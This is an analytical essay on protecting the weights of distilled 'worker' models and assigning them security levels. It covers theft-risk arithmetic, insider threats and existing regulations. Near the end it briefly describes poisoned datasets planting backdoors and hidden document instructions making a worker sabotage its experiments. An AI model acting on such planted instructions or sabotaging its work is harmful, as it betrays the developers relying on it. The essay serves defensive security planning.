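Each release is a deliberate exception to the rule that weights don't leave the enclave. A guard can't tell whether an encrypted drive holds the worker or a tenth of the teacher. To prevent a swap, the developer could record a fingerprint of the worker (a short code computed from the file's contents) when training ends, and have two people check the drive against it. Thiergart and colleagues already want two authorised people to approve sensitive operations on covered weights. The developer should apply the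 same rule to a release, even if the worker falls below the threshold for a covered model.

The training text also needs protection. The draft standard lists a model's outputs among the critical assets, because an adversary could use them to distil or reverse-engineer the model. Some thieves might prefer the text to the worker, because the text is smaller once compressed and a rival laboratory could use it to train a model of its own design, perhaps a larger and better one. The text also contains the teacher's solutions to the company's problems word for word, whereas the worker may retain them only partly. If the worker is trained inside the enclave, the text never has to leave.

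The teacher's daily plans have to be sent to the workers, and at 0.1 GB a day they come to about 9 billion tokens a year. That is more text than DeepSeek seems to have used to teach R1 to imitate good solutions. The plans would probably be less useful as training examples because they leave out the teacher's reasoning, but a thief who collected them for a year could still learn a lot without stealing the weights. The developer could reduce this risk by deleting each plan once the workers have finished with it.

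### The expected loss

The number of copies matters less than the number of places from which someone could steal one. Ten thousand copies in one cluster may all load the same file from the same storage system, under the same administrators. A second cluster has its own storage, administrators and building, and a thief needs to find a weakness in only one cluster.

If each of n sites has a chance p of losing its model in a given year, and the sites are independent, the chance of at least one theft is

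1 − (1 − p)^n

If each site has a 2 percent chance of theft, the chance of a theft from at least one of ten sites is 18.3 percent. The expected loss is the chance of a theft multiplied by the value of the stolen model. The table sets the teacher's value at 100 and assumes that a worker is worth 40.

| Models and sites | Yearly chance of theft | Value of the model | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
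| Teacher at one site | 2% | 100 | 2.0 |
| Workers at ten sites | 18.3% | 40 | 7.3 |
| Teacher at all ten sites | 18.3% | 100 | 18.3 |

A developer that keeps its teacher at one site and runs workers at ten has a total expected loss of 9.3, about half of what it would be if the teacher ran at all ten. Nearly four-fifths of the 9.3 comes from the workers, so further spending on security would probably do more good at the workers' sites than at the teacher's sealed site.

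The value of 40 is a guess, though the months-of-lead rule gives similar figures. If open-weight models trail the teacher by six months and the worker trails it by two, the worker has a four-month lead over open-weight models, two-thirds of the teacher's lead. Squaring that fraction gives 44 percent of the teacher's value. A worker that trails the teacher by three months would be worth 25 percent. These figures leave out uses such as speeding up a rival's research, where even a short lead might be worth more.

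| Worker's value (teacher = 100) | Expected loss from workers at ten sites | Total, including the teacher at one site |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.8 |
| 25 | 4.6 | 6.6 |
| 40 | 7.3 | 9.3 |
| 70 | 12.8 | 14.8 |
| 90 | 16.5 | 18.5 |

If each worker is worth more than about 11 percent as much as the teacher, the workers account for more of the expected loss than the teacher does. The arrangement still reduces the total expected loss until each worker is worth about 89 percent as much as the teacher. Workers seem unlikely to be worth that much unless the worker lag is very short.

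A more serious objection is that the calculation gives every site the same 2 percent chance of theft, although the purpose of the arrangement is to protect workers less. If weaker security raised the chance to 5 percent at each worker site, the workers' expected loss would be 16.1 and the total 18.1. That is hardly better than running the teacher at all ten sites under the stricter security, but much better than running it at all ten under the weaker security, where the expected loss would be 40.1. Using workers therefore greatly reduces the expected loss if security would have been weak anyway, but barely reduces it if the developer relaxes security because it is using workers.

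Using fewer sites would greatly reduce the expected loss from theft. If all the workers were at two sites, each with a 2 percent chance of theft, it would fall from 7.3 to 1.6. Smaller models make it easier to use fewer sites because more copies fit on the same chips. A developer might still need many sites if no single place had enough electricity or space.

### Weaknesses that sites share

Real sites aren't independent, because one company's clusters usually share much of their software, many of their suppliers and some of their administrators. This can make a theft less likely than it would be if the sites were independent. If the only way in were a weakness that opened all ten sites at once, and it had a 2 percent chance of letting a thief in, the chance of theft would be 2 percent however many sites there were. The workers' expected loss would be only 0.8, since ten copies of the same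 file are worth no more to a thief than one.

More often, though, a shared weakness adds to the risks each site already has. Suppose a company-wide login system has a 5 percent chance each year of letting a thief in everywhere, on top of the 2 percent chance at each site. The chance that someone steals a worker rises only from 18.3 to 22.4 percent. But if the sealed site uses the same login system, the chance that someone steals the teacher more than triples, from 2 to 6.9 percent. The developer should therefore give the sealed site its own accounts, software and administrators, even if the research clusters share theirs.

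### Staff access

In their draft, Thiergart and colleagues propose assigning every job to one of five levels based on its access to covered models and critical systems. People at the top level would go through interviews and background checks, and the developer would screen them again every 13 months. Only they could enter the secure areas without an escort, and at least two of them would have to be there at all times. Thiergart and colleagues concede that a private company can't investigate its staff as thoroughly as a government can, and may need the government's help.

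A company could not easily treat everyone who uses a worker this way. If each person with access had a 0.1 percent chance per year of helping a thief, the chance that at least one would do so in a given year would be 2 percent for 20 people and 39 percent for 500. But most users only need to send the worker prompts and read its answers. If 500 people could use the worker but only 50 administrators could copy its weights, the chance that at least one administrator would help a thief would be about 5 percent.

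A model's size offers little protection against these administrators, because the limit on outgoing data applies to the network, and both the teacher and the worker in this example would fit on a few portable drives. Greenblatt therefore suggests a data centre with a single entrance, where guards search staff as they leave and people work in groups of five who watch one another. These rules would be much harder to apply at an ordinary research cluster, which has far more visitors.

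Dividing responsibilities might be more practical. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make this their main principle for protecting algorithmic insights, so that few people know a whole secret. A developer could apply it to worker weights by withholding the decryption key from whoever carries the drive out of the enclave, and by giving administrators at one cluster no access to another.

Mistakes can be as dangerous as deliberate spying. The law firm Hogan Lovells lists accidental access through faulty settings and unmonitored extra copies among the threats to model weights. Worker models make both more likely. A developer that installs six new versions a year at ten sites would have 60 sets of weights to install, track and eventually delete, not counting backups. A forgotten version loses value as open models catch up, but it could be worth stealing for months after the developer stops using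 it.

### Chips and suppliers

A thief can also get in through the hardware. The draft standard calls for AI chips that isolate their memory from the rest of the computer, encrypt everything they send to one another and run only signed code. Designers have to build in these features years ahead, and today's commercial chips don't fully provide them. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, still depend on the computer's main processor to isolate their memory. When better chips arrive, a developer will probably use the first ones for the teacher in the enclave and run the workers on older ones.

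More sites also mean more hardware to inspect. Thiergart and colleagues recommend buying from several suppliers where possible, so that the failure of one doesn't disable everything. Whether this helps prevent theft depends on how the developer combines the equipment. Suppose two encryption devices from different suppliers each have an independent 10 percent chance of failing. If both protect the same cable, a thief has to defeat both and succeeds 1 percent of the time. If they protect separate sites, a thief who wants a worker has to defeat only one and succeeds 19 percent of the time. A developer that can thoroughly inspect only one supplier's equipment might therefore do better to use it at every worker site, though a single flaw could then expose them all.

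## Which protection level a worker should get

A developer that runs workers outside its sealed site has to choose a security level for them, and existing rules give it little help. Most rules are based on what a model can do or how much computing power its training took, not on which model it came from. New York passed a law in 2025 that covered some distilled models, but removed that part in March 2026.

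### How current rules treat derivatives

The SL5 draft standard would allow a developer to set its threshold for covered models just above its workers' ability and keep the workers out of the weight enclaves. However, the assets that Thiergart and colleagues say need protection also include any AI research and software that could help an adversary develop comparable capabilities. A worker whose weights contain the developer's training methods might belong on that list even if it isn't a covered model.

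Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) bases its industry-wide security recommendations on what a model can do. It recommends precautions against opportunistic theft of the weights for models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. It recommends security roughly at SL4 for models that could replace the few experts able to develop new weapons of this kind, and for models that automate AI research. Anthropic writes that it can't commit to following these recommendations unilaterally.

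The policy has no separate rule for models that Anthropic distils from its own, so a worker would presumably get the level its own capabilities require. That level is hard to determine for AI research. A company crosses Anthropic's threshold if its models could replace its entire research staff at up to five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that probably include automation. Both conditions concern the company's models as a group, so a teacher that plans research and the workers that carry it out might cross the threshold only in combination. It is unclear which weights would then need SL4.

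Cheap workers could also bring a company to the threshold sooner. Suppose a teacher could do all the staff's work but would cost eight times as much as the staff, which is above Anthropic's limit. An equally able worker that cost a tenth as much as the teacher would do the same work for 80 percent of the staff's cost.

Anthropic considers a model's role when it decides which risks to publish. Its regular risk reports have to cover any internal model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research, which would include a worker with that job. But this rule only covers disclosure and doesn't set a security level.

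Anthropic worries much more about other companies' distilled models than about its own. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* warns that illicitly distilled models lack the safeguards of American ones, so dangerous capabilities can spread without protection. A thief who stole one of Anthropic's own workers and removed its refusals would cause the same problem, probably with a better distilled model. Anthropic already protects different models at different levels, keeping some under ASL-2 and others under ASL-3, its names for two sets of safeguards.

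OpenAI rates its cheaper models separately from its strongest ones, as it did with GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra. By contrast, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI reportedly exempts a model from its security commitment if anyone can download a more capable one.

New York came closest to a rule for worker models. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2025) applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a computing cost above $100 million. It also applied to a model distilled from one of these, if the distilled model's own final training run cost more than $5 million. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, $5 million pays for 1,000 chips for about ten weeks. A small specialist worker could easily cost less, but a general research worker would probably cost more.

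The act's definition of distillation left gaps. It covered "any supervised learning technique" that uses a larger model to train a smaller one with "similar or equivalent capabilities". A developer might have argued that on-policy distillation isn't supervised learning, since it resembles reinforcement learning, or that its worker was too weak to count as similar. The act also applied only to models distilled directly from the large models. A developer could have avoided the rule entirely by distilling a medium-sized model first and then distilling its worker from that.

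The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The law firm Cooley's comparison of the two states' rules, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), explains that the amendment removed the distillation clause and copied California's definition almost word for word.

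A worker's legal status may therefore depend on how the developer makes it. If the developer prunes the teacher, the worker is a modified version of an existing model, so the teacher's training probably counts towards the total. If the developer trains a new student on the teacher's text, probably only the student's own training counts. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so a student with 100 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens would use about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, an eighth of the threshold. The pruned worker would be a frontier model, but an equally capable new student would not.

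New York requires developers with revenue above $500 million to publish how they secure the unreleased weights of their frontier models and manage the risks of using those models in-house. The state doesn't set a security level, but it can fine these developers up to $1 million for breaking their own published frameworks, and up to $3 million for later violations. A developer whose framework promised to keep workers at SL4 might therefore be fined for keeping them at SL3.

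The amendment also weakened the rule on reporting thefts. Under the 2025 text, a developer had 72 hours to report the theft of a frontier model's weights if the theft showed an increased risk of critical harm, and some distilled models counted as frontier models. Under the amended version, theft of weights is a reportable incident only if it results in death or injury, so a developer might not have to report the theft of even its strongest model until someone is hurt.

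### Four workers to test the rules on

A developer could give each worker the same protection level as its teacher, or set the level by the worker's measured capability, its lead over open-weight models, or its role in research. Four imaginary workers show where these rules assign different levels. Suppose the teacher needs SL5 and the best open-weight model trails it by six months.

- The recent worker trails the teacher by three weeks and has not trained on private code.
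- The virology specialist is a small model that knows a lot about viruses and is good at little else.
- The code-trained worker trails the teacher by eight months in general ability, but the developer fine-tuned it on private research code.
- The year-old worker was a recent worker twelve months ago.

The recent worker needs about as much protection as its teacher. Under the months-of-lead rule, it is 5.3 months ahead of open models. If its value grows with the square of that lead, it is worth 78 percent as much as the teacher. The year-old worker is more than six months behind open models, so SL2 is probably enough.

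The virology specialist probably needs SL3 if it would mainly help amateurs, and SL4 if it could replace rare experts. The code-trained worker is two months behind open models, so it is worth stealing only for the private code in its weights. It should get the same protection level as that code.

### Inheriting the teacher's level

The US government protects state secrets in roughly this way, through a practice called derivative classification. When an official summarises a secret report, the summary is secret too, and the official doesn't have to reassess how much harm a leak would do. If the summary draws on several reports, it takes the highest classification among them.

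For a worker, the sources are the teacher and any other training data:

worker's level = the higher of the teacher's level and the training data's level

The worker trained on private code would therefore get at least the same protection level as that code, even if its teacher were an old model that needed little protection.

Derivative classification, though, depends on which information is reused, not which document it came from. Secret reports usually carry a separate marking for each paragraph, so a summary that uses only the unclassified paragraphs can itself be unclassified. Model weights can't be divided this way, because a developer can't identify the part of the file that holds a training technique or show that the rest is harmless. Filtering the training data is the closest equivalent, but researchers have tested it only on small models, and it works much better for facts than for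 skills.

Inheritance requires no testing and gives the recent worker the right level, but it also puts the virology specialist and the year-old worker at SL5, which is too high for both. It also needs a lower limit. Developers use strong models to label data for minor programs such as spam filters, and keeping a spam filter at SL5 because the teacher labeled its data would make no sense. New York's $5 million minimum would have excluded such programs.

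A worker can occasionally need more protection than its teacher. If a developer filtered virology data out of the teacher's training set and then trained a specialist on the removed data, the specialist might be more dangerous than the teacher. The formula covers this case only if the developer has also assigned the virology data a suitable protection level.

### Going by measured capability

Anthropic and OpenAI both set safeguards by capability. Under this approach, the developer tests each worker and protects it according to what it can do. The recent worker would score almost as well as its teacher and get almost the same level. The virology specialist would also get the right level, as long as the developer tested it on biology instead of relying on a general index.

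This rule gives the code-trained worker too little protection, because ordinary tests measure only skill, and a worker can contain a training technique that a rival lacks without scoring higher on any public benchmark. The rule also gives the year-old worker too much protection. Its level stays the same because its score hasn't changed, even though anyone can now download a better model.

The rule may not save a developer much today. GPT-6.2 Sol got a lower rating than GPT-6.2 Astra for AI self-improvement but the same rating for cybersecurity. If the highest rating sets the level, a worker like Sol needs the same protection as Astra.

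Capability tests can also be wrong. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which tests will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. It used to require a sixfold buffer between its models and the thresholds, but replaced that with more general requirements in 2024 because, it explained, the science of testing wasn't mature enough to predict how large the buffer should be.

The harm from such an error depends on its direction. Suppose a developer makes 20 workers, 8 of which need SL5, and its tests are wrong one time in five either way. Inheritance would put all 20 at SL5, 12 of them unnecessarily. Testing would, on average, put 2.4 there unnecessarily and leave 1.6 dangerous workers at a lower level. Testing therefore avoids 9.6 needless restrictions but makes 1.6 dangerous mistakes, so it is worth using only if a dangerous mistake does less than six times as much harm as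 a needless restriction. The theft of a dangerous worker would probably do more harm than that, though a mistake leads to a theft only some of the time.

A thief wouldn't use a worker in its normal state, so testing it that way would make dangerous mistakes more likely. Before testing, the developer should remove the worker's refusals and give it a browser and other tools, then allow it many attempts at each task. It should also test each worker before moving it out of the enclave, rather than wait for a periodic risk report. Anthropic publishes its risk reports every three to six months, and a developer that made a new worker every two months would make up to three in that time.

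### Going by lead over open models

The exemption in the European code is a simple version of this rule. The rule gives the right protection level to both the recent worker, which has a long lead, and the year-old worker, which has none.

It gives too little protection to the code-trained worker. A rival that wanted a general assistant would do better to download an open-weight model, but no open-weight model contains the developer's private code.

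The virology specialist would also get too little protection if the developer compared it with open models on a general index. It would score much lower than them in programming and mathematics, which don't matter to someone who wants a biological weapon. The developer should compare it with the best open models in biology. Similarly, a worker with no overall lead over open models could still have a dangerous lead in cyberattacks.

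The result also depends on how strictly the developer measures the lag. A worker that trails by five months has no lead by Epoch AI's headline figure and a one-month lead by its stricter test. The stricter test is safer here because a developer that relaxes security too early may have its weights stolen, while waiting an extra month is only inconvenient.

### Going by role

The fourth rule gives the top protection level to any model that can substantially speed up AI research. Its advocates can argue that a state could steal such a model and use it to develop new weapons or build a stronger model, so the theft would do more harm than the model's current test scores suggest.

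A developer applying this rule must decide how large a speedup counts. One version would require SL5 for any model that made AI research ten times faster. That could mean ten times as much progress or ten times as much work from each researcher. If half of a project's time is spent waiting for experiments, researchers who do the other half ten times faster make the whole project only about 1.8 times as fast.

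Anthropic makes the same distinction. Its threshold requires the overall rate of AI progress to double, which it notes is different from doubling researchers' productivity. In July 2026 it added that the threshold isn't met if progress stays constant or slows, even if it would have been dramatically slower without AI tools. Workers could therefore do a large share of a company's research without triggering the threshold, if something else, such as a chip shortage, slowed progress by the same amount. The threshold may be a sensible way to detect runaway progress, but it is a poor test of whether a worker is worth stealing, because a rival would gain from the worker's help whether or not the developer's own progress was speeding up.

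Sources also disagree about which level research models need. Thiergart and colleagues treat a laboratory getting close to automated research as a main reason for SL5. Anthropic expects roughly SL4 to be enough, although it wants developers to show that even teams backed by top-tier states couldn't use stolen weights to cause a catastrophe. SL4 seems too low for that aim. On RAND's scale, it should stop a capable state's standard operations, but a state would probably make stealing an automated researcher a top priority.

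The rule gives the recent worker the right level and also covers the code-trained worker, whose job is AI research. It misses the virology specialist, which can't help with that research. It puts the year-old worker too high, because an old research model still speeds up research compared with having no AI. To avoid this, the rule would have to count only the improvement over what an open-weight model could provide.

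Dividing the work among specialists could defeat the rule. Each specialist might fall below the threshold, while a thief who stole all of them would have most of a research assistant's abilities. Officials who handle state secrets face a similar problem, because facts that are harmless separately can become secret when combined. A developer should judge specialists as a group if the same intruder could reach all of them.

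### Comparing the rules

| Worker | Level it probably needs | Inheritance | Measured capability | Lead over open models | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent worker | SL5 | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| Virology specialist | SL3 or SL4 | Too high | Right if the tests cover biology | Too low on a general index | Too low |
| Code-trained worker | Same as the code | Right or too high | Too low | Too low | Right or too high |
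| Year-old worker | SL2 | Too high | Too high | Right | Too high |

All four rules assign the same protection level to the recent worker, the one a developer would most like to use. The choice of rule matters mainly for specialists, workers that contain company secrets, and old models.

Inheritance is the only rule that never sets the level too low in these examples. That makes it the best starting point, because a developer can lower a level later but can't take back a stolen file. It would be wasteful as a permanent rule, so the developer should be able to lower a worker's level by showing that

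1. the worker has no lead over open models in AI research or in any dangerous field, even after the testers have removed its refusals, and
2. it did not train on private code or documents, or tests have failed to recover anything useful from it.

If the worker fails either test, its level should match the strongest remaining reason to steal it. The virology specialist would fall from SL5 to SL3 or SL4, and the code-trained worker would fall to the protection level of the code. The year-old worker would pass both tests and could go to SL2.

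The second test is weaker. Developers have no published tests of this kind to learn from, so a failed attempt might only mean that the testers used poor methods. Showing that the private material was never in the training data would be more convincing, but a developer can't do that if it trains its workers on the teacher's solutions to the developer's own research problems.

### What stricter protection costs

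The biggest drawback of stricter security is probably slower research. In the example with workers at ten sites, cutting the yearly chance of theft at each site from 5 to 2 percent reduces the yearly chance of at least one theft from 40.1 to 18.3 percent. If a theft would save a rival three months, the stricter security keeps the rival from gaining about 0.65 months a year on average.

A developer that cared only about staying ahead would therefore accept stricter security if it slowed research by less than about 5 percent, since 5 percent of a year is 0.6 months. Rules that ban wireless devices and require escorts and isolated networks could easily slow research by more than that. A theft that saved the rival six months would justify a slowdown of about 11 percent.

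The calculation leaves out the harm a stolen worker could do to everyone else. A terrorist attack or a wave of cyberattacks would harm the public far more than the developer, so a developer that sets its own threshold, as the SL5 draft allows, will tend to choose less security than the public would want. This is the best argument for setting a minimum level for workers by law. New York's act no longer covers most distilled models by name, but Cooley says the state's financial regulator can now make rules under the act, including additional reporting requirements. The regulator could ask developers which level each distilled model has.

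Secure sites are also scarce, but workers would take up little of the space. In *AI 2027*, experiments use 25 percent of OpenBrain's computing power, while workers would need only 0.6 percent. A developer that could secure only a small part of its computing power would have room for the workers but not for most of the experiments. It would then have to send the workers' programs to less secure clusters and bring the results back, and those programs might contain the algorithmic insights it wanted to protect.

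### Lowering a level over time

A worker's lead over open models shrinks as those models improve. If open-weight models are six months behind the frontier and the worker is three months behind, open models catch up with the worker after three months. The developer could then reconsider the worker's protection level.

This is of limited help because the worker in daily use is always a recent one. If each worker starts with a three-month lead and the developer replaces it every two months, it still has a one-month lead when its successor arrives. So the developer can never run its current worker at the lower protection level. Only retired workers qualify, and the developer could delete most of those.

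A developer could wait longer before replacing each worker, but it would then be doing research with a worse model. If it waited until each worker had lost its whole lead over open-weight models, it would be using a worker no better than a model it could download for free. The only reasons not to use the free model instead would be that it could contain a hidden backdoor and wouldn't know the company's tools.

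A fixed expiry date for a worker's protection level would be risky, because how far open-weight models lag behind changes over time. It would be better to lower the level only after a particular open-weight model has overtaken the worker in every field that matters. US officials can similarly declassify a state secret after a specified event instead of on a set date.

Private code doesn't lose value on the same schedule, so the code-trained worker should keep its protection level until the techniques in its weights are public or obsolete.

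Lowering a worker's protection level is also hard to undo. If the developer later finds that it misjudged the worker, it can move the weights back to a secure site, but someone may already have copied them. It would be sensible to have two people approve each reduction and to record the open model used to justify it, so that others can check the comparison.

### Whether equal protection defeats the purpose

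A research director could object that workers exist so that people can use them freely. If a recent worker needs SL5, the company seems to have paid for a weaker model and gained nothing, since it could run the strongest model under the same rules and get better research.

The objection is right that a worker at SL5 can't be available on every employee's laptop, which removes much of the arrangement's appeal. But workers would still leave more chips for experiments and let the developer keep the teacher at one site with a very low limit on outgoing data.

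The expected-loss example supports this answer. Under equal security, using workers roughly halved the expected loss, but relaxing security at their sites cancelled almost all of that benefit. The example valued a worker at 40 percent of its teacher. At 78 percent, the recent worker's value, the expected loss under equal security would be about 16.3, compared with 18.3 for running the teacher at every site, so the benefit is much smaller for the best workers.

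A worker can also have the same protection against outsiders as its teacher while following different rules inside. In the SL5 draft, a worker on the wider isolated network would be behind the same kind of shielded walls as the teacher but could write and run new code.

For staff who need an assistant outside the secure area, the developer could provide a weaker model that contains no secrets and is only about as good as the best open-weight model. Models at that level can already handle a lot of routine programming.

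### Keeping all research inside one network

The rival plan is to put the whole research workforce, people and AI models, inside one isolated network. The SL5 draft's network provides for most of this. The strongest model can do research directly from its enclave. The developer also doesn't have to decide how dangerous each worker is, because everything on the network gets the same minimum outer protection.

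A developer might still want workers under this plan because secure computing power is scarce. Based on the figures in *AI 2027*, the network would need 31 percent of the company's computing power if the strongest model did the research and about 26 percent if workers did it. In both cases, most of that would go to experiments.

The plan would require anyone who needs access to the network to work in a room built like a government facility for handling secrets. Thiergart and colleagues prohibit windows except where safety codes require them, and they want people to enter through two interlocking doors so that nobody can slip in behind someone else. A laboratory with hundreds of researchers would have to build such rooms for all of them or restrict who does research. Some researchers would probably leave for a competitor with fewer rules.

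Outside information would also arrive more slowly. Researchers constantly use new papers, software and datasets, any of which could contain an attack. A poisoned dataset could plant a backdoor in a model, and hidden instructions in a document could make a worker sabotage its own experiments. Thiergart and colleagues would hold all external data in a separate staging area until automatic screening cleared it, and people would review anything flagged. They concede that even the best current detection methods are inadequate against sophisticated adversaries. A worker on an ordinary cluster faces the same attacks, usually with less screening, so the risk of attack is a reason to expect delays but not to prefer the ordinary cluster.

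The plan would also put everything valuable on one network, where an intruder might find the workers, the private code and the results of every experiment. The enclaves would still protect the covered models, and without an outside connection it would be hard to send anything out, but a bribed employee could carry out a drive or remember a technique. The developer would have to divide the network into compartments, which would bring back some of the decisions about levels that the plan was supposed to avoid. Mistakes in those decisions would be less dangerous, because a worker placed in the wrong compartment would still be inside the isolated network.

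The plan's greatest weakness is timing. Thiergart and colleagues want laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. Much of the preparation, including construction and the design of more secure chips, takes years. OpenAI has said it expects to have automated researchers by 2028. The SL5 Task Force, which wrote the draft, acknowledges in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that automated AI research will probably arrive before SL5 on the present path.

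Even a well-prepared developer would need time to switch to SL5. If it waited until its workers clearly needed SL5, and made a new worker every two months, it would install about three more generations on the old network before the new one was ready. It should therefore decide to switch while its workers are still below the threshold. A developer that hasn't prepared at all will have to run its best workers with less protection than they need, or give its research to weaker ones, until the new network is built.
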